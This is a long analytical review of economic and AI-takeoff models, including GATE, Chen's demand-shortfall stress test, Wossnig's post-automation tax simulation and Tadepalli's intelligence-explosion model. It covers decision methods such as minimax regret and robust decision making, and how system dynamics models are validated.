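Trammell and Korinek review what economic theory implies once machines can do essentially all work. Automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it on its own. Wages could rise or fall, depending on whether doubling every input doubles output, how much production relies on natural resources, and whether new technology favours workers or machines.

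Total wages are output multiplied by labour's share of income, so a small difference in that share can turn a forecast rise in wages into a fall. If output rises tenfold while labour's share falls from 56 to 10 per cent, total wages rise by 79 per cent. If the share falls to 5 per cent instead, total wages fall by 11 per cent. A model that forecasts output well may therefore be useless for forecasting wages unless it forecasts labour's share equally well.

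### GATE

*GATE*, Epoch AI's simulation, models the full economic loop from investment in AI to output and back to investment. Larger training runs increase the share of tasks that AI can do, and more computing power for running AI increases the number of "digital workers" available for each of those tasks. A planner who knows the future divides computing power between training and running AI.

Users can change how easily AI work replaces human work, the returns to hardware and software research, the physical limit on chip efficiency, and the effective compute needed to automate everything. They can also change the adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand chip factories and other capital quickly. These costs affect the speed of the economic loop because they limit how fast money turns into chips. Another option adds a fixed resource, such as land, which can hold back growth even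 after AI has automated all labour.

*GATE* is mostly a tool for exploring scenarios. By default, its planner knows exactly how much computing power full automation will take. An optional add-on removes that knowledge, so investors start with beliefs about the requirement and revise them as AI improves. Epoch AI expects this to reduce investment and slow automation. The add-on represents only the uncertainty of investors inside the simulation, so a forecaster who doesn't know σ or the returns to research still has to vary those parameters herself.

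By default, the planner also takes account of every benefit of research to society, whereas real companies ignore benefits that go to their competitors and so invest too little. A second add-on lets users enter the size of this gap, and the simulated planner then undervalues research accordingly. Users have to find evidence for this number too.

Epoch AI lists several omissions in *GATE*. The model has no role for data. It represents algorithmic progress with a single number and assumes that such progress helps equally at every scale. It also leaves out new kinds of tasks and productivity growth from sources other than AI. Some of these omissions make growth look too fast and others too slow, so they don't show whether *GATE*'s growth forecasts are too high or too low overall.

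In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of *GATE*, Ryan says that the model simulates how AI revenue pays for chip factories better than earlier models do. His main objection is that, as far as he can tell, it effectively ignores superhuman performance, and he calls the assumptions behind this fatal. He couldn't see how the model represents AI that gets better at research as training runs grow, or AI that finds much faster ways to build chip factories. He also found no division of computing power between experiments and other uses, though he thinks companies use more of it for research than for training or useful inference.

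*GATE* lets digital workers become more efficient than people at the tasks they take over. That covers part of what Ryan wants, but doing the same work more efficiently is different from having ideas that no person would have had. Ryan found the paper reasonably easy to understand, but he spent only about three hours on the review and skipped or skimmed some sections, so the model may cover some of the points he thought were missing.

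When Ryan ran *GATE* on its website, its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median forecast, and he couldn't tell which parameters were responsible. He suspected that he disagreed with the equations and that no choice of parameters would compensate. A modeller could test this by searching *GATE*'s parameters for a run that matches his forecast. If one exists, the disagreement is about parameter values, and that run shows which ones. If none exists, the equations rule out his view, and readers shouldn't take even the model's widest range as covering all reasonable opinions.

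### When displaced workers stop spending

In *GATE*, the planner consumes or invests everything the economy can produce, so there can be no shortage of demand. Chen (2026) models such a shortage in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, and describes the model as a stress test rather than a forecast.

Its feedback loop starts when companies replace workers with AI. Income shifts from wages to profits, and because people spend a larger part of their wages than of their profits, consumption falls. Other companies then miss their sales targets and cut costs by automating more. New work pulls in the opposite direction, since AI also creates jobs, such as checking what it produces. The change in labour's share of income each year is

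new work − direct displacement − β × sales shortfall

The feedback parameter, β, measures how strongly companies respond to disappointing sales by automating. It is unrelated to the β in Jones's equation.

Chen varied all the parameters together in 2,000 draws. In the median draw, new work absorbs the displaced workers without a crisis. In the roughly 14 per cent of draws where demand falls short by more than 30 per cent, companies adopt AI quickly and new work appears slowly. The depth of the crisis depends most on how fast AI capability grows and how fast new work appears.

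A shortfall of 30 per cent would be extraordinary. For comparison, Chen says American consumers cut spending by 5 per cent in the 2007–2009 recession and by 17 per cent in the 2020 lockdown. Chen likens the 14 per cent probability to the chance of a major financial crisis in any given decade, but most financial crises are far milder than a 30 per cent shortfall would be.

The loop is stronger in Chen's model than the evidence suggests because the model assumes that people spend only 15 per cent of their capital income. The form of the equation forces this figure once Chen assumes that people spend 85 per cent of their labour income. Chen acknowledges that published estimates for capital income are 30 to 40 per cent. If labour's share of income falls from 56 to 36 per cent, consumption drops by 26 per cent relative to output with Chen's figure, but by 16 per cent if people spend 35 per cent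 of capital income.

The model also has a tipping point, and its formula doesn't agree with the simulations. Chen's proposition says that displacement becomes explosive when AI capability grows faster than

f × (1 − βm) / (βm)

where m is the part of wages that people spend (0.85) and f measures how readily companies substitute AI for labour (0.15). With Chen's β of 0.3, the threshold is 0.44 a year, and allowing for new work makes it slightly higher. Yet Chen's "extreme" scenario, which the paper presents as an example of the explosive regime, has a growth rate of only 0.40, and the "rapid" one has 0.20. The proof has a related problem. In its equation for small disturbances, a larger β makes labour's share more stable, the opposite of what the proposition claims. The simulated crises may still follow from the equation for labour's share, but the formula can't tell a user when to expect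 them.

Chen bases the growth rates on METR's measurements of AI capability, but the length of task that AI can complete has been growing at about 1.9 a year in natural logarithms, nearly ten times Chen's rapid rate. Both rates could be right, because capability has no agreed unit. But f then has to use the same unit as the growth rate, and Chen takes f from a separate study by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The software loop had the same problem of multiplying two elasticities on different scales, and here it affects the model's most influential parameter.

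Direct evidence that displacement has begun is weak. Chen compared 22 groups of occupations and found that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in the groups most exposed to AI. But wages in those groups had also grown more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before the current generation of AI products. The extra slowdown in the later period was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Chen found no significant relationship between exposure and employment.

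Chen's model and the growth models disagree most importantly about what happens to profits. When £100 moves from wages to profits in Chen's model, consumption falls by £70. In *GATE* and the three-term sum, money that people don't consume can pay for chips, which strengthens the economic loop. Chen includes investment in total demand but doesn't connect it to profits in the main equations. If companies and their owners spend the extra profits on data centres, demand may not fall even as workers lose income. If they keep the money, the growth models overestimate both output and chips. A model that covers both cases needs the elasticity of investment with respect to profits, which neither approach estimates.

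### Unemployment with fixed wages

A forecast of unemployment can look robust because the modeller held something fixed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a simulation includes an uncertain parameter called matching efficiency, which measures how readily jobseekers and companies with vacancies find each other. When this parameter varies fourfold, AI's effect on unemployment changes only from 3 to 4 percentage points. The effect therefore changes by roughly 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent change in the parameter, which would be remarkably stable by the standards of the models above.

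But suppose the simulation also holds wages fixed. In a real labour market, some people would accept lower pay to keep or find a job, so part of the damage would show up in wages instead of unemployment. Fixed wages rule this out at any matching efficiency. Lower wages could also reduce spending, as in Chen's model, and put other people out of work. A forecaster can conclude that she doesn't need a precise value for matching efficiency in this model, but to find out whether 3 to 4 points is a reasonable range for unemployment, she would have to let wages change and rerun the simulation.

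### The gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the others

In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise GDP by only about 0.7 to 1.6 per cent over a decade, according to Chen's account. Chen's stress test starts from the same substitution parameter, f, but in the rapid scenario it produces a fall of 20 to 40 per cent in labour's share of income. Chen attributes the gap to three assumptions:

| Assumption | Setting that reproduces a modest effect | Chen's rapid scenario |
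|---|---|---|
| Response of automation to weak sales (β) | close to 0 | 0.30 |
| Growth of AI capability a year | 0.05 or less | 0.20 |
| Share of spending by the richest fifth | ignored | 59% |

The last row matters because well-paid office workers do much of the spending and are also highly exposed to AI. In Chen's example, a 10 per cent income shock, weighted by each group's exposure, reduces total consumption by 3.9 per cent, and the richest fifth accounts for 3.5 percentage points of that.

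The evidence for the three assumptions varies greatly in strength. Survey estimates of the richest fifth's share of spending range from 47 to 65 per cent, so 59 per cent is a reasonable figure. The growth rate of capability depends on an undefined unit. Chen chose β to match how fast labour's share fell in past episodes of rapid automation, but globalisation and the rise of very large companies also contributed to the share's long decline, as Chen notes elsewhere. If β includes some of their effect, it is too high. Chen finds that a crisis requires all three amplifiers, so a reader who rejects β has no reason to expect a crisis from this model.

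Acemoglu's forecast concerns output and Chen's concerns who receives it, so they contradict each other less directly than their numbers make it appear. A modest rise in GDP would be compatible with either forecast, because Chen's model allows GDP to grow while consumption falls, and only data on wages and spending could distinguish them.

Acemoglu's forecast differs from the models of explosive growth mainly because it leaves out the feedback loops. Chen describes Acemoglu's AI as a one-way shock that changes who does which task but doesn't lead to more investment in AI or better AI research. The economic loops would be tiny even if a modeller added them to Acemoglu's estimate. If capability rises by 10 ECI points a year, as before, growth of 1.6 per cent in a decade adds less than 0.002 to the three-term sum. But this growth estimate doesn't limit the strength of the software loop. If AI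 improves mainly at narrow tasks, Acemoglu could be right about the next decade's GDP while AI research accelerates.

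## Does the policy conclusion survive?

A government can sometimes choose the right policy without knowing which forecast is right. If a levy on AI revenue raises more than a tax on robots whether AI adds 2 per cent to output or 50 per cent, the finance ministry can choose the levy before economists agree on a forecast. A precise forecast can also be a poor guide to policy. In the invented employment simulation above, AI raised unemployment by 3 to 4 percentage points at any matching efficiency. But the simulation held wages fixed, so it couldn't be used to test whether letting wages adjust would save more jobs than retraining people.

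Claims about the level of an outcome, the ranking of policies and the size of an intervention need separate tests. "AI will put a tenth of workers out of a job" is a claim about level, "Retraining would help them more than a wage subsidy" is about ranking, and "Retraining will cost £10 billion a year" is about size. An error that affects every policy equally changes the level but not the ranking. It usually changes the size too, because a government facing twice as much unemployment probably needs a larger programme, even if it has chosen the right kind.

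### Running every policy through the same futures

To test a ranking, an analyst lists the policies, including doing nothing, and decides how to measure success. She then runs the model with each policy on the same set of parameter draws, so that any difference between results for the same draw comes from the policy. For each draw, she records which policy did best and by how much. She then finds the draws in which the best policy changes and looks for a short condition that describes them, such as "computing power is scarce and research tasks are long". A minister can judge whether such a condition is plausible, which is hard to do with a list of 30 parameter values.

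Suppose a government can restrict AI research now or wait for better evidence. The losses below are invented and include the damage from AI and the burden of the policy.

| Policy | Cost if feedback is weak | Cost if feedback is strong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 80 |

Regret is a policy's cost minus the cost of the best policy for the same future. If feedback is strong, waiting costs 100 and acting early costs 20, so the regret from waiting is 80. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that means acting early, and the government doesn't need to estimate the probability of either future.

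A government willing to use probabilities can calculate how likely strong feedback must be to justify acting early. If p is the probability of strong feedback, acting early costs 10 + 10p on average and waiting costs 100p, so acting early costs less whenever p is above 11 per cent. Two forecasters who put p at 20 and 90 per cent should therefore both recommend acting early, even though they disagree sharply about the future.

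That agreement depends on restrictions costing little. If acting early cost 50 under weak feedback and 60 under strong feedback, the break-even probability of strong feedback would be 56 per cent. Two forecasters with similar estimates of 50 and 60 per cent would then recommend opposite policies, the first waiting and the second acting early. The minimax regret choice would also switch to waiting, which has a largest regret of 40, against 50 for acting early. Estimating the costs more carefully may therefore improve the policy choice more than refining p.

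### Robust decision making and scenario discovery

Robust decision making extends this comparison to thousands of futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described the approach in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts start with a proposed policy, search for futures in which it fails, change the policy to deal with those failures, and test it again. Conventional analysis instead looks for the best policy in the most likely future. A policy is called robust if it does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, even if another policy would do better in the most likely one.

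The search often leads to policies that change as evidence arrives. In the example, the government could pass a law now that imposes restrictions only if measured AI progress accelerates. Suppose this policy costs 2 under weak feedback and 28 under strong feedback. Its largest regret is 8, slightly lower than that of acting early.

The analyst should then look for ways the new policy could fail, such as a trigger that comes too late. In the earlier example, forecasts with a total elasticity of 0.9 and 1.1 differed by only 13 per cent after a year, so officials watching the pace of progress might not notice the difference in time. If a late trigger raised the cost under strong feedback to 70, the new policy's largest regret would be 50, and acting early would again be the better choice. The government could instead base the trigger on something that changes sooner than the pace of progress,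 such as AI's share of research work.

Scenario discovery turns thousands of failures into a short description. Benjamin Bryant and Lempert set out the method in 2010, using an algorithm statisticians had designed to find unusual regions in data. The algorithm starts with the whole parameter range and repeatedly cuts off a thin slice that contains few failures, until the remaining box consists mostly of failures. Analysts judge the box by its density (the share of futures inside it that are failures) and its coverage (the share of all failures it contains).

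Tadepalli's model of the software intelligence explosion gives a simple example. Suppose a policy of waiting fails whenever an explosion occurs, which happens in 49 per cent of the draws. In a recalculation from the model's formulas and ranges, the single condition "AI becomes more than 2.5 times as efficient each year" defines a box in which about 80 per cent of the draws end in an explosion (its density). The box also contains about 80 per cent of all the explosions (its coverage). Narrowing it to the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth raises the density only to 85 per cent and cuts the coverage to 35 per cent. The wider box is probably more useful to a government that wants to know when waiting is dangerous.

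Most AI scenarios come from expert judgement instead. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five stories about the transition to advanced AI, placed on two axes, the speed of progress and how few organisations control the most advanced systems. The story in which progress reaches a plateau has a benign ending, with cheap, widely available AI, and a harmful one, in which a research group breaks the safeguards on an open model and hackers use the uncensored versions that spread online. Such stories can include politics and public reactions that no simulation covers, and they help policymakers think of new failures. But these five were chosen before any particular policy was tested, so a government can't tell from them how much of the plausible range would make its policy fail.

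### When an extra case changes the answer

The main practical objection to minimax regret is that one extra case can reverse the answer. Suppose someone points out that early restrictions could backfire by driving research to a less careful country. In that future, the loss is 120 from acting early and 20 from waiting. The largest regret from acting early is then 100, compared with 80 from waiting, so the rule favours waiting. The rule doesn't use the probability of a backfire, so a case that almost everyone considers absurd would have the same effect if it had the same losses.

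Adding another policy can also reverse the rule's choice, even if the rule rejects the new policy. In the original example with two futures, the government might also consider subsidising AI research, which produces a net gain of 90 if feedback is weak and a net loss of 300 if it is strong. The regret from subsidising is 280 under strong feedback, so the rule rejects it. But under weak feedback, the subsidy does better than both other policies, which raises the regret from acting early from 10 to 100 and the regret from waiting to 90. The rule therefore switches to waiting. It is odd for a government to drop its preferred policy because someone has proposed another that it would reject. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this problem in 1954.

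Robust decision making is less sensitive to a single extreme case when analysts count how often a policy does well, but the count depends on which futures they include. If they double a parameter's range, a policy that did well in 90 per cent of futures may do well in only 60 per cent. Critics who prefer ordinary probabilities also argue that anyone who leaves out a case because it is far-fetched has already judged its probability and should state that judgement.

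Defenders can reply that the method needs much less of that judgement than a full forecast does. In the backfire example, acting early has the lower average cost as long as strong feedback is at least 11 percentage points more likely than a backfire. People who can't agree on either probability may still agree that the gap is that large. The analyst can also publish the list of futures and policies, show which additions would reverse the recommendation, and compare the result with the choice that minimises average cost. The recommendation would still depend on the list, but readers could see when it rests on a single case.

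### Taxing an automated economy

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) separates robust conclusions from fragile ones with unusual care. Its simulation contains 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world, and tracks every payment so that money can't appear or vanish. The main question is what a country like Britain should tax if foreign companies own the AI that does much of the country's cognitive work.

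The simulated AI company charges more than its service costs to provide and sends the extra profit, which economists call a rent, abroad as a licence fee. The rent amounts to about 13 per cent of national output in the mature economy. Ordinary corporation tax does not capture it because British firms deduct the fee as a cost. If nobody taxes the rent, the foreign owner spends it on British shares.

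| Policy | Revenue, share of output | Government net worth, in years of output | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0% | 0.9 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5% | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 2.8 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to citizens | 4.0% | 0.9 | 40% |
| AI levy, robot tax and data centres at home | 5.2% | 3.2 | 48% |

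Even in this table, no single policy is best. The tax on licence fees limits foreign ownership the most, while the combined package builds the most public wealth. Wossnig also set the taxes at different rates, so the revenue comparison partly reflects those choices.

The ranking of taxes is fairly firm, but the levels and the size of the intervention aren't. Wossnig considers three conclusions robust. A levy on AI revenue or licence fees reaches the rent, and a robot tax doesn't. Companies can't avoid such a levy just by moving their servers. And an untaxed rent that foreign owners reinvest gradually transfers ownership of the economy to them. Every number is fragile, including the 13 per cent and the 69 per cent. Unemployment is the most fragile, since it changes by more than 20 percentage points depending on how many displaced workers lose their jobs instead of taking lower pay. Wossnig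 also says the model can't determine which tax rate would raise the most revenue.

The evidence for the ranking is narrower than the word "robust" may suggest. The order of the policies stayed the same when Wossnig varied the rent from 10 to 40 per cent of the value that the cognitive sector adds, and when the rent grew with automation, in one case to nearly half of output. Repeating the main comparison with 16 sets of random numbers moved the foreign share by at most about 0.2 percentage points, but this rules out only chance variation between runs. A Sobol analysis covered inequality and government net worth, not the ranking. For the other uncertain parameters, Wossnig varied one at a time with the full package of policies switched on, which shows how the levels respond but not which policy ranks first.

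Nobody has run each policy over the whole parameter range, and some of the model's extensions suggest that doing so could matter. If the foreign owner spends the entire rent on goods instead of shares, foreign ownership falls to zero even without a tax, so the policies tie on that measure. If the owner can book the licence fee in a low-tax country, revenue from the full package drops from about 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. Competition between AI companies could remove the rent, which would solve the ownership problem but leave no rent to tax.

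The most serious challenge comes from an extension in which companies offer less AI when the government taxes it. Taxing both AI revenue and licence fees then reduces output to roughly 78 per cent of its untaxed level. Without the taxes, 13 of every 100 units of output leave the country as rent, but the remaining 87 exceed the 78 produced with them. If the aim is to maximise the income that stays at home, the government would do better not to tax the rent at all, at least before counting dividends paid to foreign shareholders. Wossnig warns that the size of this effect is illustrative. The result doesn't contradict the finding that the levy reaches the rent, but the reported tests cover only which tax does so, not which policy leaves people better off.

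Some of the ranking also follows directly from the equations. The rent arises as a licence fee, which the robot tax doesn't cover at any parameter value. When Wossnig gave robots a rent of their own, the levy covered that too, because it was also paid as a licence fee. A reader who accepts this account of AI profits can trust the result, but varying parameters can't test the account. Wossnig acknowledges a similar limitation in another finding, that wealth taxes reduce inequality far more than income taxes do, partly because of how the model generates wealth.

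The ranking of taxes depends most on who owns the AI. If AI companies belong to residents, as in the United States, the rent stays in the country and mainly increases inequality there. A wealth tax can reach that rent, which it can't do if the owners are foreign. British and American politicians could therefore agree on every parameter and still be right to choose different taxes. The ranking reverses depending on whether the owners are residents, which is easy to check.

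### Slowing efficiency first

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli suggests that governments that want to slow frontier AI could slow efficiency growth before capability growth. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines how fast progress accelerates, and efficiency returns are lower in 80 per cent of the draws. In those draws, reducing efficiency returns slows progress immediately, while reducing capability returns has no long-run effect until they fall below efficiency returns.

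The direction of this advice is fairly robust within the model. The table below shows the ratio of capability returns to efficiency returns, calculated from Tadepalli's formulas. When the ratio is below 1, capability is the bottleneck and the advice reverses. The parameter k describes the spread of task lengths, and a low k means that very long tasks take up much of researchers' time. The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The other inputs stay at their central values.

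| Spread of task lengths | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.52 (many very long tasks) | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.29 |
| k = 1.31 (central value) | 1.26 | 1.81 | 3.24 |
| k = 1.87 (few very long tasks) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 4.63 |

The advice reverses in only two of the nine cells. In those cells, capability becomes the bottleneck because much of AI research consists of very long tasks and extra work on other tasks does little to make up for them. Someone who has run a large research project may find that combination plausible, so the two cells deserve attention.

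The size of the intervention is much less certain. The central estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, and Tadepalli calculates that, at that value, lowering returns by about 6 per cent would rule out an explosion. If research effort grew at its central rate, AI would then become 2.4 times as efficient each year instead of 2.5 times. But the 95 per cent interval for efficiency returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the cut the government would need to make ranges from nothing to about 60 per cent.

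A government that chose one fixed cut would get these results, again recalculated from Tadepalli's inputs:

| Cut in efficiency returns | Share of draws with an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 6% | about 44% |
| 25% | about 27% |
| 50% | about 7% |
| 60% | about 2% |

The cut that is just large enough to prevent an explosion at the central estimate prevents only about one explosion in ten. It looks tiny because the estimate is just above 1, but in most of the draws that produce an explosion, the true value is much further above 1. The same danger arises when a government sizes any policy using a best guess close to a tipping point.

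Tadepalli describes the policy as a cap that keeps efficiency returns at or below 1. In the model, this cap prevents an explosion in every draw. But to enforce it, a regulator would have to measure how fast efficiency and research effort are growing, which forecasters have been unable to do well. The regulator would also have to reduce the efficiency gained from a given amount of research, because making companies do less research could slow both growth rates and leave the returns unchanged.

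Slowing efficiency isn't necessarily the cheaper policy, either. Capping capability returns would also prevent an explosion, but at the central estimates it would require a cut of about 71 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for efficiency. Efficiency is therefore the better target unless each percentage point costs roughly 11 times as much to cut as it does for capability. The difference could be that large, because many efficiency gains come from small code changes that a regulator would struggle to see, while a government could at least test an AI system's capabilities before its release. The model doesn't include policy costs, so it can't show which policy is cheaper.

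The two effects that Tadepalli's model leaves out could change the advice altogether. If a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent an explosion anyway, a cap on efficiency would be a burden without preventing anything, and limits on chips for experiments might slow research more reliably. If AI gains superhuman research judgement, the cap could fail, because an AI far better than any person at choosing which experiments to run could accelerate research while measured efficiency stayed under the cap. A regulator who measured only the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score could miss this.

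### When a measurement is worth having

A high sensitivity index shows that a parameter affects an outcome, but a decision may not depend on that parameter. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, Tritsaris (2025) ran 500 simulations and used machine learning to find which parameters affected wages and labour's share of income. The ratio of capital to labour had the largest effect on labour's share. Tritsaris suggests policies that might change the ratio, such as public procurement and occupational regulation. But the simulations don't include what those policies would cost or how much they would change the ratio, so a government can't use the result to choose between them.

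Value of information is a more direct guide to what policymakers should measure. It is how much a measurement would reduce the average loss from a decision. If every possible result would lead to the same choice, the measurement has no value for that decision, even if it is scientifically interesting.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of strong feedback is 49 per cent and that acting early and waiting have their original costs. Acting early then costs 14.9 on average. If the government could first learn whether feedback was strong, it would act if it was, at a cost of 20, and otherwise wait, at no cost. The average cost would fall to 9.8, so perfect information is worth 5.1. Its value would be highest, at 8.9, if the probability of strong feedback were 11 per cent, because the expected costs of acting and waiting are closest there. Variance is highest at 50 per cent, so a research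 programme that aims to reduce variance could neglect the cases in which information would help a decision-maker most.

Tadepalli's inputs show the same difference. Research effort has the second-highest first-order Sobol index, 0.11. Suppose a government counts an explosion as strong feedback and treats the shares of draws as probabilities, though they aren't forecasts. Learning the exact growth of research effort could move the probability of an explosion to anywhere between roughly 20 and 80 per cent. That whole range is above the 11 per cent threshold for acting early, so the government would act early whatever it learned, and the measurement would have no value for this decision.

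Learning the growth rate of efficiency could change the choice. If AI's efficiency grew by a factor of less than about two each year, the probability of an explosion would fall below 11 per cent and waiting would be the better choice. The growth rate is that low in about 23 per cent of draws. Knowing it would be worth about 2 units, or two-fifths of the value of perfect information. The growth rate also has the highest Sobol index, but it is worth measuring here because some results would reverse the decision.

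The priorities change again if the government has already decided to act and wants to know whether to slow efficiency or capability first. The growth of research effort divides both returns, so it cancels out of the comparison. But σ and the spread of task lengths can reverse the answer, although their Sobol indices are only 0.02 each. Even if either one turned out to be at the bottom of its range, capability would be the bottleneck in only about half of the draws. A government would usually need to learn both, so funding only one study could waste most of the money.

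A measurement also has to arrive in time. Wossnig found that the later a government introduces a wealth tax, the more unequal the economy ends up, and that each delay does more harm than the last. If a study of AI feedback takes three years and the delay does more harm than even perfect information would prevent (5.1 units), the government should act early and revise the policy when the results come in.

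## Validating a model of something that has not happened yet

No AI takeoff has happened, so nobody can judge a takeoff model the way a weather service judges its model, by comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed. A modeller can still check whether each equation makes sense, try the model on cases with known answers, and compare its early predictions with new data.

System dynamicists have argued about such checks for decades because they also simulate one-off events with little data. Jay Forrester and Peter Senge published a widely used list of tests in 1980. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* counts 17 tests in that list, grouped by whether they cover a model's structure, its behaviour or the policy advice people draw from it.

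*Model Validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) describes three stages of testing. The modeller first compares each equation with existing knowledge of the real system, without running a simulation. She then runs the model under unusual conditions that could expose a faulty equation. She compares the model's results with historical data only after completing the first two stages. *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (Barlas, 1996) keeps the same three stages.

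The order of the tests matters because it determines how a modeller responds to a failure. If the model fails an early test of its structure, she needs different equations, and Barlas warns against making ad hoc parameter changes to keep the old ones. Once the structure has passed, a poor match with the data is a reason to adjust parameters. If she starts with the data, she may adjust the parameters until the wrong equations fit.

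### Checking the equations

The simplest test is to change the unit of a variable and rerun the model, because the choice of unit should never change the forecast. The equation dA/dt = kA(1 + 0.1 log A), which earlier gave explosive growth that never became infinite, fails this test. If algorithmic efficiency, A, is set to 1 today, the total elasticity E is 1.1. If A is set to 1 for the algorithms of 2019, today's level is about 700 and the same equation gives an E of 1.06. The choice of base year can't affect how fast AI improves, so the equation needs an explicit reference level, which the modeller has to justify.

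The boundary test examines which variables the model calculates and which the modeller supplies. The AI Futures Model takes the growth of computing power as an input, which is reasonable for predicting when AI could do all coding if chip supplies follow their trend, but not for studying a boom that speeds up those supplies. The modeller can check whether a boundary is too narrow by adding the missing feedback loop at a plausible strength and seeing whether her conclusion changes. It did in the earlier example, where adding the economic loops raised the total from 0.8 to 1.05.

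Extreme conditions are useful for testing a model because people often know what should happen in them, even when they can't predict the normal case. Without any chips for experiments, AI research should almost stop. But if researchers and experimental computing power matter equally at the start, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 2.58, the main estimate by Whitfill and Wu, then research without chips would continue at about a third of its normal rate. So even if 2.58 describes how companies responded to past prices, it can't hold for every mix of inputs. Kwa's simplified model has the opposite problem, because research stops completely if all the human researchers leave, even when AI does 99.9 per cent of the tasks. That is realistic only if the last 0.1 per cent is indispensable.

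Each parameter should also correspond to something in the real world, with a plausible value. *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (Sterman, 1983) recommends estimating parameters from interviews, surveys and engineering data instead of from the overall trend the model is meant to explain. A modeller could estimate the duplication of research effort, for example, by asking research managers how often two teams run the same experiment. The *AI 2027* assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last is harder to check. It describes the shape of the trend, so nobody can measure it separately.

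### Trying the model on other cases

A good model of cities should work for both New York and Calcutta once the modeller enters each city's parameters. Sterman's list includes this "family member" test. For a takeoff model, the chip industry is an obvious family member, because it has its own feedback loop but no explosion. If the equations predict an explosion when given plausible values for chip design, something is wrong with them.

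Barlas also suggests looking for a modified version of the real system. Chinese AI companies are close to one, because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. If σ is well below 1, a company short of chips should gain little from extra researchers. Evidence that such companies improve algorithms as fast as American rivals with similar staff would count against a severe compute bottleneck, though less so if they mainly adopt published ideas from others.

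He also tests a model by finding the parameters that affect it most and considering whether the real system would be equally sensitive to them. Near the tipping point, raising E by 0.01 can nearly double a ten-year forecast. Real companies and governments would react long before then, for instance by buying more chips or restricting research. The extreme sensitivity may therefore mean that the model leaves out these reactions, although real AI research could also have a tipping point.

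*Diagnosing Surprise Model Behavior* (Mass, 1981) describes how a model of the American economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology unexpectedly produced a "long wave", a slow cycle of boom and decline. The team at first regarded it as an aberration, but gradually gained confidence that it was real as they collected literature and data that could support or refute it.

The growth spurt discussed earlier could serve the same purpose for AI, since a company could check its own accounts for the bottleneck that the model predicts. But a surprising result can also come from a programming error, like the bug that titotal helped uncover by running the *AI 2027* model backward. The modeller should therefore check the code before looking for real-world evidence.

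### Why different feedback fits the same history

Barlas, in *Tests of Model Behavior that can Detect Structural Flaws*, considers reproducing past data a generally weak test of a causal model, because the model needs to produce the "right behavior for the right reasons". The test is especially weak for models of AI takeoff, because AI did little AI research during the period the data cover.

Suppose people and AI labour combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, which means that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 and each input has a fixed weight. If AI's weight is 2 per cent, doubling AI labour raises research effort by only 1.4 per cent (2^0.02 = 1.014). OpenAI's staff grew by about 130 per cent a year after late 2022, and no available measure of research effort is precise enough to detect an extra 1.4 per cent amid that growth.

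In an invented example, two models describe the same company, whose staff grow 2.3-fold and whose algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Both models leave out computing power for experiments. Whenever efficiency triples, AI labour doubles in the model with weak feedback and grows tenfold in the one with strong feedback. While AI's weight in research effort is 2 per cent, that effort grows 2.29-fold a year in the weak model and 2.37-fold in the strong one. To reproduce the tripling of efficiency, the return to research, r, must be 1.32 in the weak model and 1.27 in the strong one. Both values are well within the published range, and both models fit the past exactly.

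The models separate as AI does more of the research. Progress accelerates by itself when r × e × c is above 1:

| AI's weight in research effort | r × e × c, weak feedback | r × e × c, strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 1.34 |

The strong model passes the tipping point when AI's weight reaches about 37 per cent, while the weak model never passes it, even if AI does everything. More data from the years when AI's weight was 2 per cent would hardly help to choose between them. At a weight of 10 per cent, research effort would grow 2.27-fold a year in one model and 2.66-fold in the other, a difference that a company with good records might detect. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI's share of research spending is probably still low compared with staff and experiments, so most of the existing data are of little use for choosing between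 the models.

A modeller can check whether her historical data support the feedback in her model by removing AI's contribution to research, refitting the other parameters and comparing the two fits. If the model without feedback fits almost as well, the original model's match with history is not evidence for the feedback.

Mass and Senge argue in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables* that a standard significance test shows whether the data are useful for estimating a relationship, and shouldn't decide whether the relationship belongs in the model. Sterman describes an experiment in which Mass and Senge generated artificial data from a known model, added moderate measurement error, and estimated the same equations from the data. Relationships they had built into the model came out statistically insignificant. A regression that finds no significant effect of AI on AI research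 before 2025 could be wrong for the same reason, so it is no evidence against feedback from AI to AI research.

### When the important error looks like noise

Historical fit is still worth measuring, because a model that can't reproduce the past has a problem. Sterman calls it a weak test but a necessary one. He recommends dividing the average squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)² + 2(1 − ρ) × (simulated spread) × (actual spread)

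Each spread is a standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between the simulated and actual values. A large first part means the simulation is consistently too high or too low. A large second part often means its trend is too steep or too flat. The third part measures the point-by-point differences that remain when the averages and spreads match.

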